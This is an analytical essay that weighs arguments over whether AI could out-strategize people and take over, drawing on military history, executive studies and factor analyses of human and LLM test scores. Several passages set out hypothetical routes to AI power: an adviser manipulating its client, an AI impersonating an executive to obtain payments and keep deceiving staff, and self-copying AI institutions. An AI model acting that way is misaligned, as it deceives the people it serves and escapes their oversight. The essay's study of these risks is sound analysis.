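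The American officer and historian Trevor Dupuy compared armies using a model that predicted the results of Second World War engagements from troop numbers, weapons, terrain and whether a side was attacking or defending. He concluded from what these factors didn't explain that German ground troops were roughly 20 percent more effective than their British and American opponents. He gave much of the credit to the German general staff, though Germany still lost the war. The unexplained part also includes training, experience and morale, so it isn't a measure of leadership.

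### Goldfarb and Lindsay on prediction and judgement

Recent writers on AI and war have reopened the argument over genius. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, and judgement means deciding what is worth having and what to give up for it. They argue that machine learning makes prediction cheaper, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, so armies with more AI will depend more on people.

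Their reasoning comes from economics. When bread gets cheaper, people want more butter. If an officer can state in advance what to do for every prediction, a machine can take over the whole task. Otherwise each new prediction needs another act of judgement, and thousands of predictions a day need a great many people to make them. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, an earlier version of the argument, sort military work accordingly:

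| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear aims** | Automation (logistics, administration) | Risky automation (errors in targeting) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People working with machines (intelligence, planning) | People (strategy, command) |

The argument behind the sparse-data column is outdated. It treats AI as statistics that need many relevant examples, but the best AI forecasters now roughly match top human forecasters on one-off events without many similar cases. Some of the limit remains in war, because a general seldom has market prices for a forecaster to use.

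Judgement is more complicated because the word covers both an ability and a right. Language models can set priorities when nobody has given them precise ones. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, they decided on every turn what was worth risking, though never conceding may have been bad judgement. The stronger version of Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim is that people ought to choose the aims because people have to live with the consequences, and a model's test scores can't refute that.

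The claim also provides little reassurance about a takeover. Goldfarb and Lindsay describe a machine that needs people to tell it what matters, whereas Bostrom's machine already has a goal and so doesn't need people for that.

They predicted that if a machine becomes good at solving a problem, a shrewd enemy will change the problem, perhaps by corrupting the data or by attacking the alliances and public support behind the army. This prediction has held up well. Amateurs who had learned about the ring attack did this to the Go program KataGo. In 2020 an AI pilot defeated a human F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight, but Hunter and Bowen credit Goldfarb and Lindsay with pointing out that a simpler threat fooled the program after it had adapted to complicated ones (*We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, 2023).

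Armies have largely taken the same side. The foreword to US Army War College Press' *Fighting with Data* (2026) argues that replacing military judgement with faster computation won't produce an advantage in decision-making. (A note beneath it discloses that the text was created with AI assistance.) Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint* warns that if commanders at every level consult the same AI, an army that believes it has delegated its decisions may really have centralized them in one imperfect model. Moltke's officers also thought alike, but they could still argue with one another.

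### Whether command needs another kind of inference

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen, who study international relations, go much further than Goldfarb and Lindsay. Hunter and Bowen argue that war requires abductive reasoning, that machine learning is inductive, and that no amount of data or computing power can turn induction into abduction. They therefore expect AI to be of limited use in both tactical and strategic command.

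Induction generalizes from past cases, while abduction starts from a puzzling fact and looks for the explanation that would make it unsurprising. In January 1777, British troops facing Washington's army across a creek in New Jersey saw its campfires burning through the night. In their experience, campfires meant that an army was there, but Washington had left the fires burning and marched around the British to attack Princeton. To suspect this, a British officer would have had to ask what else could explain the fires, and perhaps why the camp was otherwise so quiet.

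Bayes' rule can rank explanations that somebody has proposed, but it can't propose any. Similarly, a method for ranking plans can't come up with them. Hunter and Bowen are right that a program trained only on labelled pictures of campfires would never be able to propose either.

Their argument from how AI is trained to what it can do is much weaker. How a system learned doesn't determine what kinds of inference it can make afterwards. Natural selection, like machine learning, works only on past cases, and it produced brains that make abductive inferences. Training a language model to continue detective stories, medical histories and accounts of battles rewards it for learning how people explain odd facts, and current models readily offer several explanations when given an odd fact. The journal received the paper on 3 November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT was released, and the paper mostly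 discusses AI that is narrower than today's.

Hunter and Bowen could answer that a model only repeats explanations that people have already written down, and will fail when an enemy does something new. Some results support them. GPT-5.4 was worse than a simple guess at inferring an opponent's beliefs from the opponent's past moves, a small test of abduction. Other results suggest that models find such inference hard but can get better at it. GPT-6 Astra was far stronger than a model seven months older at Blood on the Clocktower, where the good team has to work out who is lying. Astra's rating reflects both detecting lies and telling them, so it doesn't show how much detection improved. Even so, such a large gain would be surprising if more training couldn't overcome the difficulty.

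The paper's notes list undecidability as the biggest hurdle. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. In 2019 Alex Churchill and colleagues proved that players of the card game Magic: The Gathering can set up a position that works as a general-purpose computer, so no program can always determine who will win. The theorem rules out a perfect player, but a program could still beat people, who can't decide those positions either.

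### Payne on machines as strategists

Kenneth Payne agrees with the sceptics that strategy has so far been deeply human. In *Strategy, Evolution, and War* (2018), he traces it to the psychology of a species that lived in competing groups and cared about status, loyalty and revenge. Unlike the sceptics, he concludes that a machine without that history might still be formidable, and might take risks or interpret threats in ways that a human opponent would badly misjudge. In *I, Warbot* (2021), he expects machines to excel in combat sooner than in strategy, because strategy depends so heavily on understanding people.

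How much AI systems differ from people probably depends on how developers train them. Programs that learn by self-play are little influenced by human habits. Language models learn from human writing, including writing on Cold War strategy, so they may be less alien than he expected, though they may still differ from people in some ways, such as never backing down.

An article in War on the Rocks argues that advanced AI should shape American command decisions even if its strategies are strange, because war is becoming too fast and complex to manage without it. It foresees commanders becoming the agents of a system's "possibly brilliant but incomprehensible strategies". Such a commander can't use *coup d'oeil* to check the plan, because the parts that make it valuable are the ones he can't understand. The Diplomacy expert Markus Zijlstra could at least try Diplodocus's ideas over many games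 and keep those that worked for him, but a general would have to decide whether to trust the plan before a war he can fight only once.

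## Arguments that strategic success depends on knowledge and institutions

Several critics of the takeover argument think strategic success usually depends less on the quality of one mind than on specific knowledge and on institutions that give people the means to act. The Prussian general staff, for example, used training and organization to get from ordinary officers much of what Clausewitz expected of a gifted commander.

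### Davis on intelligence and power

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom points out that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power over the world. Davis replies that a much larger increase in the animals that preceded humans had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be to people as people are to mice. Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant to a mouse, since an elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but doesn't control what mice do.

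Davis also thinks that speed only saves time, because a slow machine can do anything that a machine ten times faster can do if its users wait ten times as long.

*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that a fast machine would be dangerous precisely because it saves time. It describes a hypothetical group of artificial scientists who are no better than human ones except that they think a million times faster. They could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day, a kind of advantage that elephants don't have over mice.

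But a strategist spends much of its time waiting for other people. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the overall speed-up *S* if a share *f* of the original time goes on thinking and the thinking becomes *k* times faster:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

Suppose 90 percent of the time needed for a merger is spent on analysis and the rest on waiting for regulators and shareholders. Thinking a million times faster would make the merger only ten times faster, because the waiting would take as long as before. If half the time is spent waiting, the merger would still take half as long as before. MIRI accepts a version of this point, that a discovery requiring a giant particle accelerator can't come before somebody has built one.

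Speed would still help a machine while it waits for an opponent to act. In the minute an opponent spends writing an email, a fast enough machine could do nearly two years of thinking about its answer. Extra computation improves decisions in a contest, as it did in the board game Hex. Davis is more convincing about power than about speed, though two years of thought wouldn't reveal that a regulator has privately decided to refuse a merger.

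### Hanson on specific knowledge

Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, attributes human power to the ability to accumulate discoveries and pass them on, rather than to bigger brains alone. Chimpanzees also have some culture, but Hanson thinks culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of it. Language and free hands helped humans pass this threshold. Such a threshold would also explain why earlier brain growth brought so little power.

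Hanson concludes that competence in general comes mostly from "content", the many separate facts, methods and habits that people have worked out over time, and that insights that would improve thinking on every subject at once are rare. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he cites research suggesting that most innovation consists of many small advances. On this account, a good trade negotiator has learned thousands of specific things, such as which farm lobby can block a treaty and which concession a minister can present at home as a victory. Someone who reasons better but hasn't learned them will negotiate badly. Davis similarly argues that manipulation requires a good understanding of what people consider moral.

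*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of how the two men's predictions have turned out, quotes a thought experiment from their debate. Hanson imagined giving some people better-designed minds and leaving them in a forest. He said the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has built up so much more.

The review finds mixed evidence on whether content matters this much. AlphaGo Zero played better without drawing on centuries of human Go knowledge, which favours Yudkowsky's view. AlphaStar started from records of human games, and language models learn from a large fraction of everything people have written, which favours Hanson's. The review also counts OpenAI's Dota 2 program as evidence for Hanson, but it learned by self-play. Self-play replaced human knowledge for AlphaGo Zero, but it can't provide practice in trade negotiations with real governments.

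One reply is that the need for knowledge is no obstacle to a machine that can acquire it by reading. A language model learns more about trade law in training than a negotiator could in a lifetime. Hanson may therefore be right about what competence consists of, but his argument is less reassuring than it was in 2011, when he looked to Cyc, a database of facts that people entered by hand. A developer can now train a model on a large part of the world's writing within months.

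An AI would still lack knowledge that nobody has written down or published, such as what a minister has promised in private, who really makes the decisions in a company, and which deadlines everyone ignores. It could learn a good deal of this from company email, but only about companies that gave it access or failed to keep it out.

### Executives who changed companies

If a leader's success depends on knowing one organization, the leader should do worse after moving to another. Anecdotes aren't enough to show whether this happens. In the comments on *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, one reader mentions Tim Ferriss, an author and investor who has applied a few rules about learning to several fields. Another reader suggests that successful people may be wrong about why they succeeded, and that many others could have followed similar rules and failed. A better test would follow a whole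 group of people, including those who fail.

In 2006 Boris Groysberg, Andrew McLean and Nitin Nohria published a study of 20 executives who left General Electric between 1989 and 2001 to run other companies. General Electric was famous for training managers, and in 17 cases the new employer's share price rose when it announced the appointment. The researchers compared each company's later returns with those investors would have expected given the market's performance. They also judged whether the executive's strategic experience, such as cutting costs or pursuing growth, suited the company's needs.

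| Executive's strategic experience | Annual return relative to expectations |
|---|---|
| Suited the company's needs | +14.1% |
| Didn't suit them | −39.8% |

This suggests that the executives were good at particular kinds of strategy, not at strategy in general. Someone who had learned to cut costs could do that elsewhere, but often did badly at a company that needed to grow. The evidence is limited, because with 20 people a few disasters can make the average loss very large, and the researchers judged for themselves which executives suited which companies. Shareholders' returns also depend on much besides strategy.

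Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar used a much larger sample in 2003, with about 500 managers and 600 large American companies. Each manager had worked for at least three years at each of two or more of these companies. This let them estimate a separate effect for each manager:

$$y_{it} = \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \beta X_{it} + \lambda_m + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *y* is a result such as company *i*'s return on assets in year *t*. The term α represents conditions that affect every company that year, γ the company's permanent characteristics, and *X* its changing circumstances. The term λ is the manager's effect, which carries over when the manager changes companies, and ε is the part of the result that the other terms don't explain.

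The equation accounted for about 72 percent of the variation in return on assets without the managers and about 77 percent with them. Some managers also made more acquisitions or took on more debt wherever they worked.

Managers therefore seem to take some habits with them from one company to the next, though the company and its circumstances account for far more of the variation. But a habit of buying other companies isn't necessarily a skill. A 2013 study by Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce also suggests that boards choose new leaders partly to carry out changes they already want. When chief executives left because of death, illness or ordinary retirement, and the board hadn't been seeking a change, company policies changed no more than they usually do. They changed much more after other departures.

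In *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), Hanson says that firms are already "superintelligences" and that they improve only slowly. The executive studies fit his view that much of a company's competence lies outside its leader's own knowledge and skills. But a firm can't copy its best manager or give one employee everything that the others know. An AI could do both, so the slow progress of firms is weak evidence of how fast an AI could improve. An AI trained on thousands of company histories might also know how to cut costs and how to grow, which would remove the mismatch that hurt the General Electric executives. Nobody has yet shown that such a system can run a real company well.

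### National leaders who died in office

Comparing countries under different leaders is misleading because a bad economy can cause a change of leader. In 2005 the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths should have little to do with the economy. They compared each country's average growth in the years before and after the leader's death.

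A new leader may be better or worse than the last, so the average change could be zero even if leaders mattered a great deal. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether growth changed by unusually large amounts in either direction. In a simplified version of their method, the variance of the change is

$$\operatorname{Var}(g_{\text{after}} - g_{\text{before}}) = N + 2q^2$$

where *N* is the variance that would occur without a change of leader, and *q* is the standard deviation of leaders' effects on growth. The factor of 2 is there because both the old and the new leader contribute.

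They estimated *q* at about 1.5 percentage points a year, enough to make an economy about a third bigger after 20 years. The effect came almost entirely from autocracies, especially those without political parties or a legislature, and they found no clear effect in democracies.

This is some of the best evidence that one person at the top can matter. It doesn't show that good strategists make the difference, because a leader can also have a large effect by doing harm. China's economy grew much faster after Mao Zedong died in 1976, and his successors didn't need to be brilliant to abandon policies that had kept people poor. Growing an economy also isn't a contest against an intelligent opponent.

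Jones and Olken's results partly support the critics, because institutions largely determined how much a country's leader mattered. But if an AI gained control of a country whose institutions didn't constrain it, its judgement could matter enormously. The study doesn't show how hard it would be to gain that control.

### Drexler on planning as a service

If much of a leader's success comes from their organization, software might supply strategy without anything like a leader. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI development is heading towards "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform particular tasks. One service is developing new services, so the collection can grow to cover almost any task without being a single agent with its own goals. Drexler lists strategic planning as one of these tasks, alongside translation and spacecraft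 design.

A company could use one AI service to propose plans, another to forecast their results and a third to look for flaws, while its managers chose among them. Drexler thinks managers would keep this role. Competition may force people to hand over decisions that need split-second reactions, such as guiding a missile, but a board has time to read advice before it buys a company. In *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety*, Baumann (2020) agrees with much of this but thinks people should be much less certain about AI than Drexler's writing often implies.

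Drexler recognizes that an adviser can end up in control by manipulating its client, and he traces this to what developers reward. If they reward an adviser when the client's company does well, it has a reason to push the client towards its favourite plan, for example by exaggerating the risks of the others. If they instead reward it for accurately describing what would happen if the client chose each plan, it gains nothing by influencing the choice. But as with other causal forecasts, nobody can check the forecasts for plans the client rejects. Drexler adds that competition may still favour advisers that tell people what they want to hear.

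People can also easily combine services into something that behaves like an agent. Cicero's separate planner, language model and filters worked together to win games of Diplomacy. An owner who wants a system to make money with little supervision has a reason to connect the parts without people in between. Drexler himself lists dangerous agents built from services among the risks. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that his model still fitted reality quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. Separate services give people more places to inspect and interrupt a plan, but only if people stay between the parts.

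Drexler's other argument builds on Bostrom's point that a superpower depends on what rivals can do. A "supercapability", Drexler's term for an ability that is enormous by today's standards, is not a superpower if rivals have similar systems, as they might. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives this some support, since AI projects have adopted similar designs and can easily borrow one another's improvements.

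Drexler therefore wants defenders to use very capable services before any dangerous agent exists. One group of systems would design attacks while another designed defences, in simulations that favoured the attackers. Governments would then deploy the defences with a wide margin of safety. KataGo's developers tried something similar on a small scale by training it on examples of an attack, but it still lost to new attackers. Defenders with far more resources than their attackers might do better, but they would have to agree on what to build while the danger was still hypothetical.

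### Bundy on many kinds of intelligence

The computer scientist Alan Bundy also expects a collection of specialized systems, but his argument is about the nature of intelligence. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), he argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that AI is advancing along them in different directions, rather than moving up a single scale past mice and humans. Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion but couldn't move the pieces on a real board, and Boss, a self-driving car that won a race in 2007, couldn't play chess. Bundy adds that sending each task to a suitable program wouldn't match human intelligence, because people combine several kinds of thinking as they work.

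Bundy doesn't think general AI is impossible in principle, but he expects a "zoo" of different machines instead, with people coordinating them and taking over when one can't handle a task. He borrows an analogy with flight from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Engineers could build ever more accurate copies of a bird, but at a rising cost, and aeroplanes already do what people want.

Bundy's prediction has held up poorly in one respect. He expected systems to be "super-intelligent in a narrow area and incredibly dumb everywhere else", with the areas widening gradually, but the same few language models now forecast elections, solve planning puzzles, negotiate and run simulated shops. They are still much better at some of these tasks than at others, as one would expect from his view that intelligence has many dimensions.

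MIRI replies that the takeover argument doesn't need a single scale. Bostrom says his one-dimensional equations are a simplification, and that one could represent a system's abilities as a profile with many dimensions. He also doesn't assume a special faculty for strategy, since his superpowers are only categories of task. But this doesn't show that a system would become good at all the abilities involved, and MIRI leaves open whether other capabilities would lag far behind programming in a self-improving machine.

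Bundy's main worry is that people will give too much authority to machines that perform badly. In 1983 the American government proposed a system of satellites and lasers to destroy Soviet missiles soon after launch, which would have left no time for a person to check. Earlier warning systems had raised false alarms over a rising moon and a flock of geese, and people had prevented retaliation. A machine with no strategic ability could therefore have started a nuclear war if an institution had given it the authority.

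### Narayanan and Kapoor on power

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes a similar distinction between intelligence and power, which it defines as the ability to change one's environment. A person today can do far more than a person 10,000 years ago with much the same brain, because tools, knowledge and organizations have improved. On this view, AI could become much more capable without becoming powerful, provided people limit what it can do. They could give each system only the permissions its task requires, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs, as they do with other dangerous technology.

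*AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong". A larger problem for the argument that strategic success depends on knowledge and institutions is that people acquire power partly through skilled strategy. A skilled strategist without money or office looks for someone who has them. Companies also have reasons to give a capable system more permissions, since it then earns more. According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan himself has described a fairly near future in which chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. The AI would then have much of the power, even though the executives would keep their formal authority.

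An AI could also try to build its own institution from copies of itself. The copies would need no salaries and would have fewer reasons than human conspirators to distrust one another. But they might share blind spots, and they would lack the legal authority of a ministry or a bank.

People can sometimes use that authority by imitating someone who has it. In 1906 Wilhelm Voigt, a shoemaker with a criminal record, put on a second-hand captain's uniform, took command of some soldiers he met in the street near Berlin, and marched them to the town hall of Köpenick. He had the mayor arrested and left with money from the treasury. Voigt relied on his understanding of how Prussian soldiers responded to a uniform. The police caught him ten days later. An AI that imitated a chief executive's voice might get one large payment approved in the same way, but to keep control of the company it would have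 to go on deceiving people after they had begun to check.

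## Whether strategic abilities rise and fall together

Test scores from many people or AI systems can show whether strategic skill is usually as specific as it seemed among the 20 executives who left General Electric. If those who forecast well also tend to predict opponents well and find good plans, a good score on one test is some evidence about the other abilities. Otherwise, anyone assessing a new system has to test each ability separately.

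### Three hypotheses

- Strategy is general ability applied to conflict. Those who do well at one strategic task tend to do well at others, but only because they do well at most things.
- There is a separate strategic factor. Scores on strategic tasks are more alike than general ability would predict.
- Strategy is a bundle of weakly related skills. Knowing how well someone forecasts tells you little about how well they negotiate.

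To choose between these, researchers need to know how scores on two strategic tests, *x* and *y*, correlate among people or systems with the same general ability, *g*. The partial correlation estimates this:

$$r_{xy\cdot g} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xg}^2)(1-r_{yg}^2)}}$$

Some invented numbers show what each hypothesis predicts:

| Hypothesis | Each test's correlation with general ability | Correlation between the tests | The same with general ability held constant |
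|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Strategic factor | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.41 |
| Bundle | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Of the three hypotheses, only a strategic factor predicts a substantial correlation in the last column. If that correlation is small, the ordinary correlation between the tests distinguishes the other two.

### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. He proposed that a single general factor was responsible. Principal component analysis is a simple way to look for one. It finds the weighted sum of the test scores that accounts for as much of their variance as possible. If *K* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, this sum accounts for a share of

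$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

With five tests and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the share is 60 percent. It is still 20 percent when the five tests are unrelated, so researchers usually check that their result exceeds what random scores would give. Factor analysis is similar, but it models only the variation the tests have in common and treats the rest as noise or as specific to one test.

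Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in people's test scores. He stresses that this doesn't show that a single ability causes the correlations. Each test may draw on many small abilities, and any two tests may share some by chance. Abilities may also help one another develop, as reading helps a child acquire knowledge. A strategic factor would call for the same caution, since three games could share a factor only because they all require players to read a table of payoffs.

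### How noise can hide a common skill

Luck affects most strategic tests, and luck makes correlations smaller. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from lasting differences between the people who take it. Researchers can estimate it by giving the same people two versions of the test. Spearman also worked out how to correct for unreliability:

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{rel}_x \times \text{rel}_y}}$$

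Suppose a negotiation test and a forecasting test correlate at 0.3, and their reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.6. The underlying abilities then correlate at 0.3 / √(0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.55, which is a fairly strong relationship even though the correlation between the test scores is weak.

The correction also increases the uncertainty. With 100 people, an observed correlation of 0.3 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.11 to 0.47. After the correction, the interval is about 0.20 to 0.86, so the true relationship could be weak or very strong.

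### People in different games

In *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) tested whether people reason the same number of steps ahead in different games. They had 116 students play ten games of two kinds and told them the results only at the end.

In one undercutting game, two players each pick a number from 1 to 7. The number 4 beats anything higher, 3 beats 4, 2 beats 3 and 1 beats 2. The winner takes $10 from the loser. A level-1 player picks 4, a level-2 player picks 3, and so on.

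In the guessing games, each player aims for a multiple of the other's number. Suppose you can choose a number from 100 to 500 and aim for 0.7 times the other player's number, while the other player can choose from 300 to 900 and aims for 1.3 times yours. At level 1, you expect the other player to choose the midpoint of their range, 600, so you choose 0.7 × 600 = 420. At level 2, you expect the other player to reason at level 1 and choose 1.3 × 300 = 390, so you choose 0.7 × 390 = 273.

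| Comparison | Students at the same level in both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| All undercutting games and all guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |

A student's level in one kind of game didn't help predict their level in the other. The students' ranking didn't carry over either. If Ann reasoned at a higher level than Bob in the undercutting games, Bob was slightly more likely than Ann to reason at the higher level in the guessing games.

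This is weaker evidence for the bundle hypothesis than it looks, because students' levels barely agreed from one guessing game to another. A measure that inconsistent can't correlate much with anything else, whatever the students' real abilities. Short instructions may be part of the reason. When Georganas and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with guessing games, where players got longer instructions and had to pass a test of understanding, levels matched 41.9 percent of the time.

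A player's level is also a poor measure of skill. Level-2 players earned the most because most of the other students were at level 1. The students also took five quizzes, including a short IQ test and a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Only the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions whose obvious answers are usually wrong, clearly predicted their earnings.

General ability had a clearer effect in an experiment with a better measure of it. Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, gave 780 students a 60-question test of abstract reasoning. The students then played ten rounds of a game like Nagel's in groups of three, with 70 percent of the average as the target and 0 as the equilibrium. In the last two rounds, all three members chose 0 in 29 percent of cases in groups from the top half of the reasoning test, compared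 with 13 percent in groups from the bottom half. The more able students also earned more and reasoned further when they knew their opponents were able, while the less able students didn't adjust to their opponents' ability.

Personality also mattered. Among the 270 students who filled in questionnaires, those who were more agreeable and emotionally stable chose numbers closer to equilibrium and earned more. This effect was more than half as large as that of reasoning ability. Gill and Prowse suggest that agreeable people may be better at inferring what others think. The result is some evidence that strategic ability is more than general ability, but it comes from a single game, so it can't show whether the students had a strategic skill that would carry over to other games.

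Even expertise in one demanding strategic game may not carry over predictably to another. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to stop the game and take the larger share of a growing pot. Reasoning backwards from the last turn implies that the first player should stop immediately. Gill and Prowse describe a 2009 experiment in which 69 percent of chess players who moved first did this, including every grandmaster. In a close replication two years later, only 4 percent of first movers and none of the grandmasters did. Passing is the better choice if the opponent will pass too, so these results reflect what the players expected of one another more than how well they could reason.

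### Factor analyses of models

Researchers have applied the same methods to AI by treating each model as a test taker and each benchmark as a test. In an early analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) used 29 models, including versions of GPT-3, and 27 tasks. Three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and predicting the next word, together accounted for 82 percent of the variance. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting the next word (−0.50), so the same training may improve one ability and harm another. With so few models, however, the three-factor account fitted the data poorly.

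Larger studies have mostly found one dominant factor. One factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance across 12 tests in Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), and for 75 percent across 156 models and ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement about the number of factors mainly to changes in which models researchers test and to benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task.

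Hardly any of these benchmarks involve strategy, but *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, includes some games that partly do. The first component in the analysis accounts for about half the variance in scores. Balrog, a set of computer games, has a weight of 0.27 in this component, close to the highest weight of 0.30, so models that are good at most things tend to be good at these games. The factory-building game Factorio has a large weight in a second, much weaker component. Models score highly on this second component if they are good at long computer tasks and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest scorers were all versions of Claude. But building a factory or exploring a dungeon requires much more planning than opponent modelling, and neither tests negotiation.

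The Freeciv forecasts are a little closer to strategy. More capable models tended to make better forecasts, though this trend was more consistent at some time horizons than at others.

### Why models' scores may rise together

A general factor among models could be mostly a record of progress. Suppose four models take a forecasting test and a negotiation test:

| Model | Forecasting | Negotiation |
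|---|---|---|
| Old A | 20 | 30 |
| Old B | 30 | 20 |
| New A | 70 | 80 |
| New B | 80 | 70 |

Forecasting and negotiation ability have a correlation of 0.92 across all four models, but within each generation the better forecaster is the worse negotiator. The overall correlation would badly mislead someone choosing between the two new models. A study of people aged two to forty would have the same problem, because adults are better than toddlers at nearly everything.

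Real benchmark data mix generations in this way. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types, such as mathematics and programming. It warns that release dates and computing power strongly affect such figures. One of its measures covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that comprehension, the largest of the three factors in the 2023 study, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

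Krakauer analyzed older and newer models separately, using scores on four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92 percent of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among models released from September 2024 onward, when developers began training models to reason at length. The drop might mean models are becoming more specialized, but the later group had only four models with complete scores. With four models and four tests, even random scores would give a first component that accounts for roughly 60 percent of the variance on average. Krakauer says the data can't confirm a second factor.

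Models also learn from much of the same text, and developers train them with well-known benchmarks in mind. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers work on each one. In the deep world, models would gain strategic skill even if nobody tried to produce it. In the contingent world, they would gain it only if somebody trained for it, though customers who want good negotiators and planners give developers a reason to do so.

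Findings about people can't settle whether a machine's strategic abilities would rise and fall together. People have similar brains, grow up over similar periods and spend years at school, and any of these could make their abilities rise together. A developer can train a program on millions of games of poker and nothing else. Even if every good human strategist were also a good judge of character, a machine could be one without being the other. Cicero, an AI that plays Diplomacy, was much better at tactics than at persuasion.

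### Ranking thirty ventures

If strategy is general ability applied to conflict, benchmark scores should predict how well models do at strategic tasks. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a preprint, tested this for one kind of business forecast. It used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter. Each model read anonymous summaries of about 500 words, two at a time, and predicted which project would raise more. The model compared every pair in both orders, making 870 comparisons, and the study ranked the projects from its choices.

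| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of three investors with MBA training | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

The gap between Gemini and the managers is too large to be due to chance. The gap between Gemini and the best investor is less certain (*p* = 0.063). The managers were better at finding the big successes than their correlation suggests. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85 percent as much as the five that raised the most, compared with 50 percent for the best investor's top five. One project raised over a third of all the money, so this measure depends heavily on whether a forecaster ranked it in the top five.

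Csaszar and colleagues then compared 19 models' accuracy with their scores on three benchmarks. Taking the square root of each reported share of variance gives the correlation:

| Benchmark | Subject | Share of variance explained | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 32% | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 9% | 0.30 |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad academic knowledge | 4% | 0.20 |

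They conclude that foresight depends on deep reasoning more than on knowledge or programming, but with only 19 models, this is a guess. The 95 percent confidence interval for foresight's correlation with scores on Humanity's Last Exam runs from about 0.15 to 0.81, and the interval for MMLU-Pro runs from −0.28 to 0.60, so the true correlations could easily be equal. The 19 results also weren't all independent, because most versions of GPT-5 ranked the projects almost identically.

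Claude models came near the bottom despite high benchmark scores, which seems to count against the general ability hypothesis, but the ranking of models is noisy. When the researchers repeated the test with 26 other projects, the models' two sets of results had a rank correlation of 0.54. If that is roughly the test's reliability, correcting for the noise raises the correlation with Humanity's Last Exam from 0.57 to about 0.77. The results are therefore compatible with general ability explaining either most or fairly little of the lasting differences between models.

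The study also covers only forecasting. Nobody in it had to make a plan or outwit an opponent, and the study lists settings where competitors react as a topic for future research. It can show that a model is good at judging crowdfunding projects, but it can't test for a strategic factor, because that requires at least two different strategic tasks.

### A test that could separate the hypotheses

A better test would give many systems several measures of each part of strategy, along with measures of general ability:

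| Ability | Possible tests |
|---|---|
| Forecasting | Elections, prices, later positions in a strategy game |
| Opponent modelling | Predicting the next moves of people, fixed programs and programs that learn |
| Search | Planning puzzles with unfamiliar names, finding strong moves in newly invented games |
| Complete games | Diplomacy, negotiation and games with secret teams |
| General ability | Science questions, translation, programming |

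Every system should face the same opponents, some of them human. At least three tests of each ability would let researchers estimate reliability. The tests should also differ in format, or a factor might reflect only skill at following one kind of instruction.

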